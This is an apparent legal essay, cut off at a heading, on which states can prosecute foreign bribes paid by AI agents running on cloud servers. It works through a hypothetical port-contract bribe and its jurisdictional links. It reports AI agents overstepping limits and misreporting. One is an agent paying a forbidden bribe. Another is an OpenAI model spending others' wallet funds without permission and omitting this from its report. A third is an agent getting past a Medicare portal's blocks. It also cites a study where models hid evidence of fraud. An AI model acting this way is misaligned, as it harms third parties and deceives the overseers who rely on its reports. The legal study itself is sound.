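# Bribes Paid by Cloud-Hosted AI Agents: Which States Can Prosecute, and How They Cooperate

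## The problem, the basic law and a case to test it on

Foreign bribery is the crime of offering, promising or giving an undue benefit to an official of another country to win business or some other improper advantage. It nearly always involves at least two states, the payer's and the official's, so which state may try whom is an old question. An AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model and takes steps itself to pursue a goal, can involve several more states. It can run on rented servers in a third country, use a model from a company in a fourth, and pay in a digital token that the recipient turns into cash in a fifth. Any of these states might have a claim to prosecute, and any might hold evidence the others need. It is also harder to say who committed the crime than when the middleman is human.

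### How an AI agent runs and pays

A post on the AI policy website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, gives the everyday example of an AI agent that tells its user the best train from Paris to London and then books the ticket.

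An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software feeds the model the goal, the instructions and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes the next step, which might be an email or a command to a payment program. The software carries out the step, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. Controlling an AI agent therefore often means controlling the text that its model produces, as *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) points out. The developer, the company that built the model, shapes that text through training, safeguards and background instructions. The operator, the person or company that deploys the AI agent, gives it a goal and access to money.

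Many operators rent the machines from a cloud host such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), which groups its data centres into "regions", including one in Ireland and one in Virginia. The operator picks a home region, but the model may run elsewhere. AWS offers a setting called "cross-Region inference" that can automatically forward requests to a model in a different region. By default, AWS tries to serve each request in the region it came from, and it sends requests to other regions as load and capacity require.

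The operator chooses once, at the start, how far requests can travel. One version of the setting keeps them within a geography such as the EU. The worldwide version costs about 10% less, according to AWS's *Global cross-Region inference*, and only this version would let work move from Ireland to Virginia. A company could therefore run part of a task in the United States because it took the cheaper option, without any person choosing the country for any single step. But the logs, which stay in the home region, record where the system processed each request.

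To pay anyone, the AI agent needs money that software can move. A bank account might work, but stablecoins would work better. A stablecoin is a crypto token that aims to keep a steady value against a reference. In *Stablecoins*, Hernández de Cos (2026), who heads the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, puts the share tied to the US dollar at about 98%. The company that issues a stablecoin promises to buy it back at a fixed price, though in practice the largest issuers place some obstacles to redemption.

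Holders keep stablecoins in wallets, each with an address and a secret key that authorises payments. A wallet that an exchange keeps for a customer is "hosted", and the exchange will usually have checked who the customer is. The holder of an "unhosted" wallet keeps the key, and such checks largely do not apply. Every transfer appears on a public ledger, the blockchain, which shows addresses but not names. Large issuers can freeze tokens and regularly do so once they know a criminal holds them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international standards against money laundering, and its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) singles out direct transfers between unhosted wallets as a channel for criminal misuse.

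Products that combine the two technologies are already on sale. Circle, which issues the dollar stablecoin USDC and is one of the two largest stablecoin issuers, provides wallets for AI agents. According to Circle's *Agent Wallets*, the AI agent can hold and send funds by itself within limits that the user sets, such as a daily or monthly ceiling or a list of addresses that it may or may not pay. The AI agent never sees the wallet's key. Circle also screens every transfer against sanctions lists before it goes out, but this would do little to stop a payment to an official's relative, because few such relatives are listed.

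AI agents still appear to pay only small sums. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, examined x402, a payment standard that lets software pay for a web service as part of the request for it. About $52.7 million had moved through x402 since May 2025, 99.6% of it in USDC. After removing addresses that paid themselves and other suspect flows, Hodge estimated that AI agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining $25.6 million, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million. The range is wide because an AI agent and a simple script leave the same trace on the blockchain. These figures don't show the most an AI agent could pay an official, because x402 was built for very small purchases and a bribe would more likely go as an ordinary transfer.

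### What counts as foreign bribery

The OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1997) ("the Convention") defines the crime. Each state bound by it (a "Party") must make the conduct in Article 1 a crime under its own law. Prosecutors therefore bring charges under a national statute, never under the Convention itself. The statutes differ in wording. The OECD's Commentaries on the Convention, which the negotiators adopted on the same day as the text, allow this as long as a conviction requires no proof beyond the elements of Article 1. Those elements are as follows.

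- "Any person." Article 1 covers whoever pays, on their own behalf or for someone else. Article 2 adds companies, but a Party whose legal system has no criminal liability for companies may use other penalties, such as non-criminal fines.
- "Intentionally." The payer must mean to do it. Article 1 does not define the word further.
- "Offer, promise or give." An offer is enough, even if no money ever moves. The size of the benefit is irrelevant, and so is its result.
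- An "undue pecuniary or other advantage". Money counts, and so does any other benefit. Local custom is no excuse, and neither is the plea that nobody wins business there without paying. The benefit is lawful only if the written law of the official's country, including its case law, permits or requires it.
- "Directly or through intermediaries." A payer cannot escape by sending the money through someone else.
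- To a "foreign public official". This means anyone who holds a legislative, administrative or judicial office of a foreign country, or performs a public function for it. Carrying out a delegated task in public procurement is such a function. Staff of a state-controlled enterprise count too, unless it competes on normal commercial terms without subsidies or privileges. Nothing in the definition requires the official's country to be a Party.
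- "For that official or for a third party." The benefit may go to a relative, a friend or a political party.
- In order that the official "act or refrain from acting" in relation to official duties. Any use of the position will do, even one outside the official's powers. The Commentaries give the example of a company executive who bribes a senior official to lean on the colleague who awards the contract.
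- To obtain or retain business "or other improper advantage" in international business. It does not matter that the company was the best bidder and might have won honestly. An improper advantage is something to which the company was not clearly entitled, such as an operating permit for a factory that fails to meet the legal requirements.

Article 1 also requires parties to punish anyone who incites, aids or authorises the bribe. They must punish attempts and conspiracies to bribe a foreign official to the same extent as attempts and conspiracies to bribe one of their own.

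The Convention covers only the supply side of a bribe, the person who pays, and not the demand side, the official who asks for the bribe or takes it. The Commentaries avoid the traditional term "active bribery" for the payer's crime because lay readers might think the payer always makes the first move, when sometimes the official has pressed for the money. The demand side falls under national law and the United Nations Convention against Corruption (UNCAC), which has far more member states and covers both sides.

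The Convention also excludes small "facilitation" payments, which get officials to do their ordinary work, such as issuing a licence. These payments are generally illegal in the official's own country, but the negotiators did not think that prosecution from abroad was a practical or effective remedy. The OECD's Council took a stricter line in 2009, when it recommended that governments periodically review their approach and encourage companies to prohibit or discourage such payments. It replaced that recommendation in 2021. The exception does not cover payments made to win a contract, however small.

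### What a state may forbid and where it may act

A state's law can cover a bribe even when its police have no power to act on it. The Supreme Court of Canada drew this distinction in *R v Hape* (2007), which the textbook chapter *General Principles Affecting the Scope of Corruption Offences* (2018) takes as its starting point. A state's power to legislate ("prescriptive jurisdiction" in the judgment) lets it make rules that bind people, and its power to enforce lets it compel them by arrest, search or seizure. The court also named a power to adjudicate, which belongs to a state's courts and overlaps with the other two.

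The limits on enforcement are fairly firm. A state may not enforce its law on another state's territory without that state's consent. The UK Parliament can make it a crime for a British company to bribe an official abroad, but British police cannot arrest the official in the official's own country, or seize a server in Dublin, unless the local authorities agree. Treaty duties to help, such as the one in Article 9 of the Convention, are therefore important. International law is much vaguer about how far a state may legislate. It requires some link between the state and the conduct, and lawyers sort the accepted links into a few grounds.

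- Territory: the offence happened in the state, wholly or (as Article 4 of the Convention expressly allows) in part.
- Nationality: the offender is a citizen of the state, or a company registered there, wherever the act took place.
- Effects: the act took place abroad but had substantial and direct consequences inside the state.
- Protection of the state: the act took place abroad but harmed the state's own national interests.
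- Universality: the crime is so grave that any state in which the offender is present may try it.

Of these grounds, states most widely accept territory and nationality, although common-law countries were long reluctant to rely on nationality. Canada extended its foreign bribery law to its nationals abroad only in 2013. The effects ground developed in competition law and remains controversial where the harm is purely economic, as it is when a company loses a contract. Anti-corruption treaties rarely include protection of the state as a ground for jurisdiction; as of 2018, the African Union's convention was the only multilateral one to do so expressly.

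Universality began with piracy and now extends to war crimes. *General Principles Affecting the Scope of Corruption Offences* cites the legal scholar Evan Lestelle, who compares corruption to piracy as a crime against the global market and wants national laws to reach further so that bribe-payers have nowhere to escape prosecution. Because this is a proposal for reform, a prosecutor who wants to charge a bribe today would do better to look for a link of territory or nationality.

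More than one ground for jurisdiction can apply to the same bribe, and more than one state can rely on each ground. The question is how these rules work when software makes the payment.

### The test case

Searches of the news and the wider web in early December 2026 found no prosecution of a bribe paid by an AI agent. The newest foreign bribery case in the results involved money demanded and paid by people. On 16 November, the US Department of Justice announced its first charges under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, which targets foreign officials who seek or take bribes, against a former Honduran consul general in Atlanta. According to Steptoe's *DOJ Brings First Charges Under The Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026), the indictment alleges that she made a Tennessee company pay for its customers' access to consular appointments. For now, bribes paid by AI agents have to be analysed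 by applying the general law to an invented case.

A company in the United Kingdom wants a $2 million port contract in a country called State P. It tells an AI agent to win the contract. The agent uses a US developer's model and runs on servers in Ireland, with overflow to Virginia. It sends $60,000, or 3% of the contract's value, to a wallet belonging to the brother of a State P official. It pays in a dollar stablecoin from a US issuer, in three transfers. The brother cashes out the tokens at an exchange in the United Arab Emirates.

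| State | Link with the bribe |
| --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | Home of the company |
| State P | The port, the contract and the official |
| Ireland | Servers on which the AI agent normally runs |
| United States | Developer of the model, issuer of the stablecoin, overflow servers in Virginia |
| United Arab Emirates | Exchange at which the brother cashes the tokens |

State P has joined UNCAC but not the Convention, so it cannot call on the help that Parties to the Convention owe one another. The UK company is not listed in the United States. A listing would have given American prosecutors an easy basis for jurisdiction, because the main US law against foreign bribery, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 (FCPA), applies to companies with securities on the US market.

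The case comes in four variants. The payment is the same in all of them, and what changes is the human part in it.

- Variant A: a director of the company ordered the bribe, and the AI agent delivered it.
- Variant B: the director set only the goal of winning the contract, after a warning that the AI agent might resort to bribery.
- Variant C: the company had forbidden bribes, and the AI agent paid one anyway.
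- Variant D: nobody knows who the operator is. The transfers are there on the blockchain for anyone to see, but investigators have no idea that a UK company is behind them.

Variant A needs no defence, since it is an ordinary bribe delivered by an AI agent. There is some evidence that Variant C is plausible too, though it may seem far-fetched to some readers. Rivasseau put 16 recent models into a simulated company where an AI agent found evidence of fraud and harm to people, and most of them explicitly chose to suppress the evidence for the sake of the company's profit. The test involved hiding a crime rather than paying an official, so it does not measure how often an AI agent would break a ban on bribes, but it does show that current models will sometimes put an employer's profit above the law.

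*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) is closer in subject. It studies AI agents that hold posts in simulated governments and sometimes act corruptly. Its authors warn that their corruption rates reflect the simulated rules and prompts and are not a guide to real governments. Nor are the rates a guide to how a real company's AI agent would behave. Variant C is best treated as something that could happen, though nobody has measured how often.

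Krook analyses two situations much like variants C and D. In the first, a user gives lawful instructions and the AI agent goes beyond them and commits a crime. In the second, the user is anonymous and nobody can tell what the user intended. Such anonymity is easy to achieve. Hodge notes that public registers let people declare that an AI agent's address is theirs, but the declaration is voluntary and unverified, and most people do not make one. In the x402 payments that Hodge studied, no human approves the individual transfer, so there may be no employee who remembers making it.

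## Who the offender is when software pays

In the test case the AI agent runs on servers in Ireland, but even if that gave Ireland jurisdiction, an Irish prosecutor would have no case unless somebody had committed an offence. Article 1 of the Convention covers what "any person intentionally" does, so the prosecutor needs a person and must show that this person intended the bribe. A human middleman who hands over cash usually meets both requirements, whatever the company's directors knew, but an AI agent that sends stablecoins may not meet either.

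### Tool, intermediary or offender

A court could treat the AI agent as the operator's tool, as an "intermediary" under Article 1, or as an offender in its own right.

The tool reading needs no new law. A director who tells an AI agent to pay the official's brother has paid the brother, just as if the director had used a banking app. Both the act and the relevant state of mind are the director's. But a tool has no intention of its own, so if the director did not mean to bribe anyone, the prosecutor has to find some other human who did.

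Article 1's wording on intermediaries, like the phrase "directly or through a third party" in the UK's Bribery Act 2010, normally brings to mind consultants, relatives and shell companies. Even if a court stretched it to cover AI agents, the wording only describes how the money is paid, and the person behind the payment must still intend the bribe.

Under the English doctrine of innocent agency, someone who commits a crime through a person who does not know what they are doing is a perpetrator rather than a mere helper. Krook recounts *Saunders and Archer*, in which a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, unaware of the poison, handed it to their child. The court convicted the husband of murdering the child. An AI agent fits this pattern if the director ordered the bribe, but in that case treating the agent as the director's tool works equally well.

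An AI agent cannot itself be an offender under current law, because it is not a legal person. The Law Commission (2025), which reviews the law of England and Wales, wrote that criminal liability for what AI does might one day become a law reform project. According to the New Law Journal, the commissioners also discussed giving AI systems some form of legal personality. They said AI was not yet advanced enough to warrant this, but might be in the near future.

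Courts regularly convict companies, which have no minds or bodies either, and supporters of convicting AI agents can cite this in their favor. But a corporate conviction works because it hurts shareholders, who have capital at risk, and officers, who have careers at risk, as Slabe (2026) explains in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*. The only comparable people behind an AI agent are its operator and developer, whom a prosecutor could charge directly instead. Krook's practical objection is that a user can replace a banned copy of a model by starting another, while a ban on the whole model would also affect everyone who used it lawfully.

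For now, the intention required for bribery has to come from a human being. A chapter of *The Reasonable Robot* (2020) accepts that punishing AI might deter crime and express condemnation, but concludes that the drawbacks and the radical legal changes required are too great. It prefers modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people. The rules on jurisdiction would also be hard to apply to an AI offender, because it would have no nationality on which a state could base a claim and no body to extradite.

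### What the director meant

Variant A, in which the director ordered the bribe, is easy. The UK offence of bribing a foreign official requires the payer to intend both to influence the official in that role and to win business or a business advantage. An order to pay the brother so that the official will favour the company shows both intentions.

Variant B is the hardest of the three. The director wanted the contract and had been warned that the AI agent might resort to bribery. Taking a known risk is recklessness, which in English law falls short of intention. Krook discusses users whose AI agent goes further than they asked, and relies on *Chan Wing-Siu*, a Privy Council decision under which a person could be liable for an accomplice's further crime if they had foreseen it as possible. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), and foresight is now only evidence from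 which a jury may infer intention.

The warning therefore helps the prosecution but is not conclusive, and much would depend on what the director did after reading it. Suppose the director set no limit on which addresses the wallet could pay, gave no instruction against bribes, and funded the wallet with $60,000 that ordinary bidding expenses would not explain. A jury might well infer that the director expected a bribe and wanted it paid. The inference would be much weaker if the warning was a line of boilerplate in the developer's terms of service.

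The word "authorise" in Article 1(2), the paragraph on complicity, seems to fit Variant B better than "give" does, but the director must have authorised an act of bribery, and general permission to spend money is not enough. American law is somewhat more favourable to the prosecution. Under the FCPA, a person who pays a go-between "knowing" that the money will reach an official commits the offence, and awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge unless the person actually believed otherwise. A warning that the AI agent would probably bribe someone could meet that standard, but a warning that it might do so would not. However, Congress wrote the rule for payments to another person, so a court would have to decide whether it applies at all when the go-between is software. The prosecution must also prove a corrupt purpose separately.

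In Variant C, the company had forbidden bribes. Peterson and Nolette (2025) describe two similar invented cases in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* ("scienter" is the guilty state of mind that most crimes require). In one, a struggling hospital tells an AI agent to maximise receipts and obey the law. After some months, the agent starts assigning false billing codes so that the government pays more. In the other, a small trading firm forbids its AI agent to break securities law. Unknown to the firm, the training material contained an old version of the statute book, from before Congress expressly outlawed "spoofing", which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does a lot of it.

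Peterson and Nolette argue that no human in either story acted "knowingly" or "willfully", as the American statutes require. At worst someone was negligent, which is not enough. A court also could not easily convict a manager for the AI agent's conduct, because constitutional due process generally forbids imprisoning people without some personal blame.

Their reasoning carries over to the director in Variant C, though the examples favour the defence, and Peterson's job is to defend companies against government enforcement. Nobody in the examples receives a warning, so they do not help with Variant B. Every human in them also remains ignorant throughout, which may not happen in practice. The bribe in the test case goes out in three transfers. An employee who noticed the first, understood it and topped up the wallet for the second would intend to bribe from that moment, and what followed would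 be an ordinary crime. Investigators who face a Variant C defence should find out who could see the wallet's balance and when they looked.

A real episode now bears on how plausible Variant C is. On 26 June 2026, an internal OpenAI research model was working on a task involving Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain whose tokens have no monetary value. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports that the model could not get test tokens from the usual free sources. It wrote a script to derive accounts from publicly known recovery phrases, the lists of words that unlock a wallet. The search returned 362 addresses, and the model spent tokens from one of them. In its written reasoning, it had raised the question of whether this was ethical and answered that the funds were effectively abandoned. Its final report left out where the tokens came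 from, and OpenAI discovered the episode only on 25 September.

The model's justification relied partly on the tokens being worthless, so the episode is weak evidence about spending real money and even weaker evidence about paying bribes. But the model spent funds without permission in order to finish an ordinary task, and its summary would not have alerted the operator.

### How a company becomes liable

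The company is the more attractive defendant, since it won the contract and can pay a fine. It has no mind of its own, so most legal systems attribute to it the intention of certain people who work for it, though they differ on which people.

Under American federal law, a company is liable for crimes that its employees and legal agents commit within the scope of their work and at least partly for its benefit. Having forbidden the conduct is not in itself a defence. In *United States v Hilton Hotels* (1972), an appeals court upheld a company's conviction although its purchasing manager had acted against company policy and express instructions. If a human employee had paid the bribe in Variant C, the company's rule against bribery would probably not have protected it from liability.

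The AI agent breaks this chain because, as Peterson and Nolette point out, the company's liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees, and in Variant C no employee has any. They add that even if courts treated the AI agent as an employee, prosecutors might never prove its intent, because it is mostly unclear how a model reaches a decision. This may be too pessimistic, since OpenAI had a written record of its model weighing whether to use the tokens. A prosecutor could show a jury such a record, although the text a model writes may not reflect what drove its output.

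The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed that courts treat an AI system's conduct as a company's own where the company controls the system and benefits from it. Courts would infer the state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. Slabe calls the proposal elegant but objects that the quality of the company's safeguards would not affect its guilt, and that a pattern may be hard to prove. The second objection is serious for the test case, which consists of one bribe to one official.

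Under UK law, a company used to be guilty only if someone who represented its "controlling mind and will" had the necessary intention, which in practice meant a few directors and very senior managers. Krook still describes the law this way, but for bribery it changed on 26 December 2023, under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. A company now commits the offence if a senior manager commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities, or in deciding how to manage them.

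The director in the test case very likely qualifies as a senior manager. The company is therefore guilty in Variant A. In Variant B it is guilty if and only if the director is, and in Variant C it is not liable. "Individual" means a human being, so an AI agent could run the company's entire bidding operation and still not be a senior manager.

A failure-to-prevent offence seems made for Variant C, since the prosecution need not show that any manager knew of the bribe. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act it must prove three things, leaving aside which companies the section covers:

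- A person "associated" with the company, meaning someone who performs services for it or on its behalf, bribed another person.
- That person intended to obtain or keep business, or a business advantage, for the company.
- The bribe was one for which the associated person is, or would be, guilty under the Act's main bribery offences.

The company then has a defence if it proves it had adequate procedures to prevent such bribes. Australia has had a similar offence since September 2024, which applies when an "associate" bribes a foreign official for the company's profit or gain. Associates include officers, employees, legal agents, contractors, subsidiaries and others who perform services for the company. Adequate procedures are also a defence in Australia.

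An AI agent probably cannot be the associated person, because both statutes require a person. In UK legislation that word covers human beings, companies and other bodies of people, but not software. The argument for including AI agents is that the Bribery Act defines the relationship by what someone does for the company, regardless of the capacity in which they do it. An AI agent that writes the bid, deals with officials and sends the money does what a sales consultant would do. But a court would be reluctant to stretch a criminal statute that far.

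Even if "person" were read broadly enough to include software, the associate must also have committed bribery, or something that would amount to it, and bribery requires intention. Prosecutors must therefore prove the payer's state of mind, though not the managers'. No court appears to have ruled on whether software can be a "person" or have the required intention.

If a company forbids bribes but supervises nobody, and a consultant it hires pays one to win it the port contract, the company commits the UK offence because it had no adequate procedures. Oddly, if the same company gives the consultant's job to an AI agent, and the agent sends the same $60,000 to the same wallet, there is probably no offence. Hiring an outside firm to run the agent would not by itself create one. The firm is a person and performs services for the company, but somebody at the firm would have to have intended the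 bribe.

### The developer and the cloud host

The US developer made the model that made the payment, and the cloud host ran it on its machines. If either committed an offence, it would most likely be complicity, which the Commentaries on the Convention leave to national law to define. In English law a helper must intend to assist the crime and must know its essential matters, a rule that Krook takes from *Johnson v Youden* (1950). Knowing that AI agents sometimes break the law is not enough. A developer with many thousands of customers will not normally know that one of them is bidding for a port in State P, or that the official's brother has a wallet.

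In Variant C, a complicity case against the developer or the cloud host meets an earlier obstacle, because complicity requires that someone committed the offence. If no one intended the payment as a bribe, there was no offence for them to aid. They are therefore safest in the same case as the operator.

Krook suggests that a developer might be criminally negligent if it foresaw a type of crime and built no safeguards against it. This could matter for some crimes but hardly for bribery, because the Bribery Act has no offence of negligently paying a bribe or negligently helping someone else to pay one. Krook also notes that the common law seldom punishes people for failing to act, but may do so where they had the power to control the offender, as in a 1907 case about a man who sat beside a dangerous driver. Krook thinks an AI developer is not in that passenger's position when a user instructs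 the model.

That seems right for a developer that publishes a model and has no further contact with it. A developer that runs the model for its customers, monitors what they do and can close their accounts is much better placed to notice and stop a bribe. If its monitoring flagged the planned payment, and an employee understood the flag but let the work continue, a prosecutor could argue that the developer had both knowledge and control. In Variant A that might be enough for complicity.

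The cloud host is even further removed from the bribe, because it rents out machines and has little reason to look at what customers do on them. In *Twitter v Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about a terrorist attack, the US Supreme Court held that platforms open to everyone did not aid the attack merely by serving the terrorist group as they served other customers. A criminal court would probably not be stricter with a host that knew nothing about the bribe.

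The table shows the likely outcomes, on the assumption that the state in question has jurisdiction over the defendant.

| Possible defendant | Variant A: bribe ordered | Variant B: goal set after a warning | Variant C: bribes forbidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director | Guilty | Depends on proof of intention | Not guilty |
| Company, US employer liability | Guilty | Depends on the director or another employee | Not guilty, unless an employee knowingly took part |
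| Company, UK senior-manager rule | Guilty | Same as the director | Not guilty, unless a senior manager knowingly took part |
| Company, failure to prevent (UK and Australia) | Guilty unless its procedures were adequate | Depends on whether any human associate meant the bribe | Probably not guilty, unless a human associate knowingly took part |
| Developer | Guilty only if it knew of the bribe and helped | Same, and only if someone else committed the offence | Not guilty |
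| Cloud host | Guilty only if it knew of the bribe and helped | Same, and only if someone else committed the offence | Not guilty |

### Krook's count of 20 outcomes

Krook tries to measure the gap using five scenarios: an AI agent that goes beyond lawful instructions, a user who sets out to commit a crime, a user whom nobody can identify, a group of users, and a team of AI agents that pass work to one another. In each scenario, Krook asks whether each of four parties would be liable: the user, the AI agent, the developer and the "tasker", a human whom the AI agent hires online for a piece of work. The party is clearly liable in 1 of the 20 outcomes, that of the user who sets out to commit a crime. In 10, liability depends on proof of knowledge, intent or negligence, and in the other 9 the party is not liable.

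The nine are parties who are not liable, not nine crimes with nobody to blame, though Krook's call for reform rather encourages the second reading. The AI agent accounts for five of them, because it is not a legal person and so cannot be liable in any scenario. Krook's tables contain a plain "no" only eight times. Krook rates the developer's liability as "unlikely" or "very unlikely" in three more places, and the total of nine seems to come from counting the one "very unlikely" as a no.

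Krook's "no" on the unidentified user's liability is also doubtful. A person who orders a bribe commits the offence even if the police never learn their name, though prosecutors then have no defendant to charge.

The count is therefore a poor measure of the size of the gap, and it was never an estimate of how often each scenario would arise. Krook's scenario of the AI agent that exceeds its instructions is still relevant to the test case. In that scenario, the user, the AI agent and the developer are not liable, and only a tasker who knew about the crime could be. The test case has no tasker, and without one Krook's scenario becomes Variant C, in which nobody on the paying side can be convicted.

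### The Medicare portal

In Australia, an AI agent has done something that might have been a crime if a person had done it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government body, then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance programme.

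The portal refused some of the AI agent's requests. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent "found a way around those blocks". OpenAI later explained that the agent had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

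OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. The company told the government on 10 September by emailing a public inbox for reporting security flaws. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it for nine days. When Albanese announced the intrusion later that month, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

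No authority has publicly said whether OpenAI committed an offence. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian-language report citing the Australian broadcaster ABC, said a task force would check whether the company had broken Australian law, though government sources thought it unlikely that it had. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the AI agent broke no current law, but this is the outlet's own statement. It also reports that the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry there had been no investigation or prosecution because nobody had formally reported a crime.

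Under Australia's Criminal Code, a prosecution would probably have had trouble proving the required state of mind. The offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person who intends to cause the access and knows that it is unauthorised. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". If this is true of everyone at the company, the AI agent did the act and no person had the required state of mind, as in Variant C.

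Australia had a strong territorial link, since the target was a government portal holding Australian data, and a company admitted what its AI agent had done. The police still did not investigate. They gave a procedural reason, so the episode does not prove that existing offences could not apply. It does suggest that bribery would be harder to pursue, because the victim here was a government that knew about the intrusion and could have reported it, while neither the payer of a bribe nor the official who takes it wants to involve the police.

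On 10 November the Australian government said it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that the government has not published the review's findings. Recommendation 3 asks the government to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their AI agents. The government also plans to create an AI safety regulator and to bring its AI legislation to parliament in 2027.

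Recommendation 8 is that departments consider a new failure-to-prevent offence and criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company that developed a model would be guilty of the new offence if the model later did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. This would avoid the associated-person problem, because the offence would depend on the model's conduct rather than on a crime by a human associate. Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

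For a bribe, the proposal targets the wrong company, because it would cover the developer of the model but not the operator that set the goal, funded the wallet and won the contract. This gap was not apparent in the Medicare case, where OpenAI was both developer and operator. Slabe's own draft offence has a similar limit, since it applies to a company that "developed and deployed" the AI system. It also requires harm above a statutory threshold, and the harm from a $60,000 payment is hard to measure if the operator was the best bidder anyway.

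Other proposals would extend liability to the operator. Krook wants strict liability for users where the risk is common knowledge. Peterson and Nolette suggest that legislatures could lower the required state of mind to negligence for some crimes, or extend the American doctrine that makes responsible corporate officers liable for certain food and drug offences without proof of fault. Slabe is wary of strict liability in criminal law because courts would convict careful companies along with careless ones.

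The failure-to-prevent model avoids that objection by allowing a defence of adequate procedures. To cover Variant C, a legislature would have to apply the model to operators and treat the AI agent's payment as the bribe without proof that anyone intended it. Article 1 does not require this, since it obliges Parties to punish only intentional bribery.

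## Where a bribe sent by software takes place

After showing that somebody intended the bribe, a prosecutor must connect it to a state. Territory is one of the two most widely accepted grounds for jurisdiction. It is usually easy to establish for a cash bribe, because the money is handed over in an identifiable place. In the test case, however, the director who started the AI agent was in a different country from the machines that made the payment.

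Assume the director worked in London, the official stayed in State P, and the AI agent emailed the official an offer before sending the first of the three transfers. Where the bribe took place matters most in Variants A and B. In Variant C, probably nobody committed an offence, so there is no offence to locate. In Variant D, investigators do not yet know where the operator was.

### What the Convention requires

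Article 4(1) of the Convention requires each Party to establish jurisdiction over foreign bribery committed "in whole or in part in its territory". Under Commentary 25, one of the OECD's notes on the text, Parties should interpret this broadly and should not demand an "extensive physical connection to the bribery act". The text dates from 1997, and nothing in Article 4 or its Commentaries deals with computers. Leibold (2015), in *Extraterritorial Application of the FCPA Under International Law*, points out that the text also sets no limit on how far a state may extend its jurisdiction.

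A server in Dublin is physical, but whether it is connected to the bribery act is a harder question. A computer that did the company's accounts while somebody bribed an official elsewhere would have no such connection, so much depends on what the server was doing at the time.

If writing an offer on an Irish server means that the bribe took place partly in Ireland, Article 4(1) also requires Ireland to give its courts jurisdiction over every foreign bribe for which software writes the offer there. Ireland would not have to prosecute them all, because Article 5 leaves prosecutors their ordinary discretion.

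### Offering, promising and giving

An offer, a promise or a gift is enough on its own under Article 1, so a prosecutor needs only one of them to have happened at least partly in the prosecutor's own country.

An offer is a message sent from one place and received in another. In *Treacy v DPP* (1971), a man posted a blackmail letter on the Isle of Wight to a woman in West Germany. The House of Lords held by a majority that he had made his demand in England, when he posted it. A court that applied the same reasoning to bribery would place the offer where the payer sent it. With an AI agent, that could be London, where the director gave the instruction, or Ireland, where the software wrote the email and sent it some hours later.

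A promise commits the payer to a later benefit. It reaches the official in the same way as an offer, but it may not need words. An official who has agreed to a price of $60,000 could reasonably take a partial payment to their brother as a promise of the rest.

Giving is different because the benefit has to reach someone. It begins with the AI agent's command to the wallet program and ends when the brother gains control of the tokens, wherever he is at that moment. The steps in between, on the blockchain and at the stablecoin's issuer, raise separate questions about the payment route.

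These acts can take place in different countries even within one bribe. Under AWS's worldwide setting, a model in Ireland might write the email and one in Virginia might write the command for the second transfer. Investigators could in principle use the logs to trace each message and payment to a region, but they would have to discard most entries. For example, a call that summarised the tender documents or worked out the bid price would not be part of the bribe, even if it helped to win the contract.

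### Four candidate places

Large bribery cases usually touch several states, according to *The OECD Convention on Bribery* (Pieth, Low and Bonucci, 2014). The book lists the places where people acted, where the effects were felt, where the actors were, and where someone prepared or laundered the funds. Leaving the funds aside, a court might choose any of four places as the location of a bribe sent by an AI agent.

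**Where the human gave the goal.** London is the only place where a person on the paying side acted with a guilty mind. In Variant A, the order to pay the brother is also the last human step before the crime. Variant B is less clear because the director typed only an instruction to win a contract. But if a jury infers that the director intended this to lead to a bribe, typing the instruction started the bribe just as an explicit order would have.

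**Where the servers ran.** The offer came into existence on a machine in Ireland or Virginia. Nobody there knew about it.

State P, where the official received the offer, is the traditional choice for the place of the offence. This choice does not depend on any technical detail, and State P is also the state whose public service the bribe corrupts. Some laws may treat the offence as complete when the payer sends the offer, but the place of receipt still counts if the law also accepts the place of the result.

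**Where the benefit was felt**

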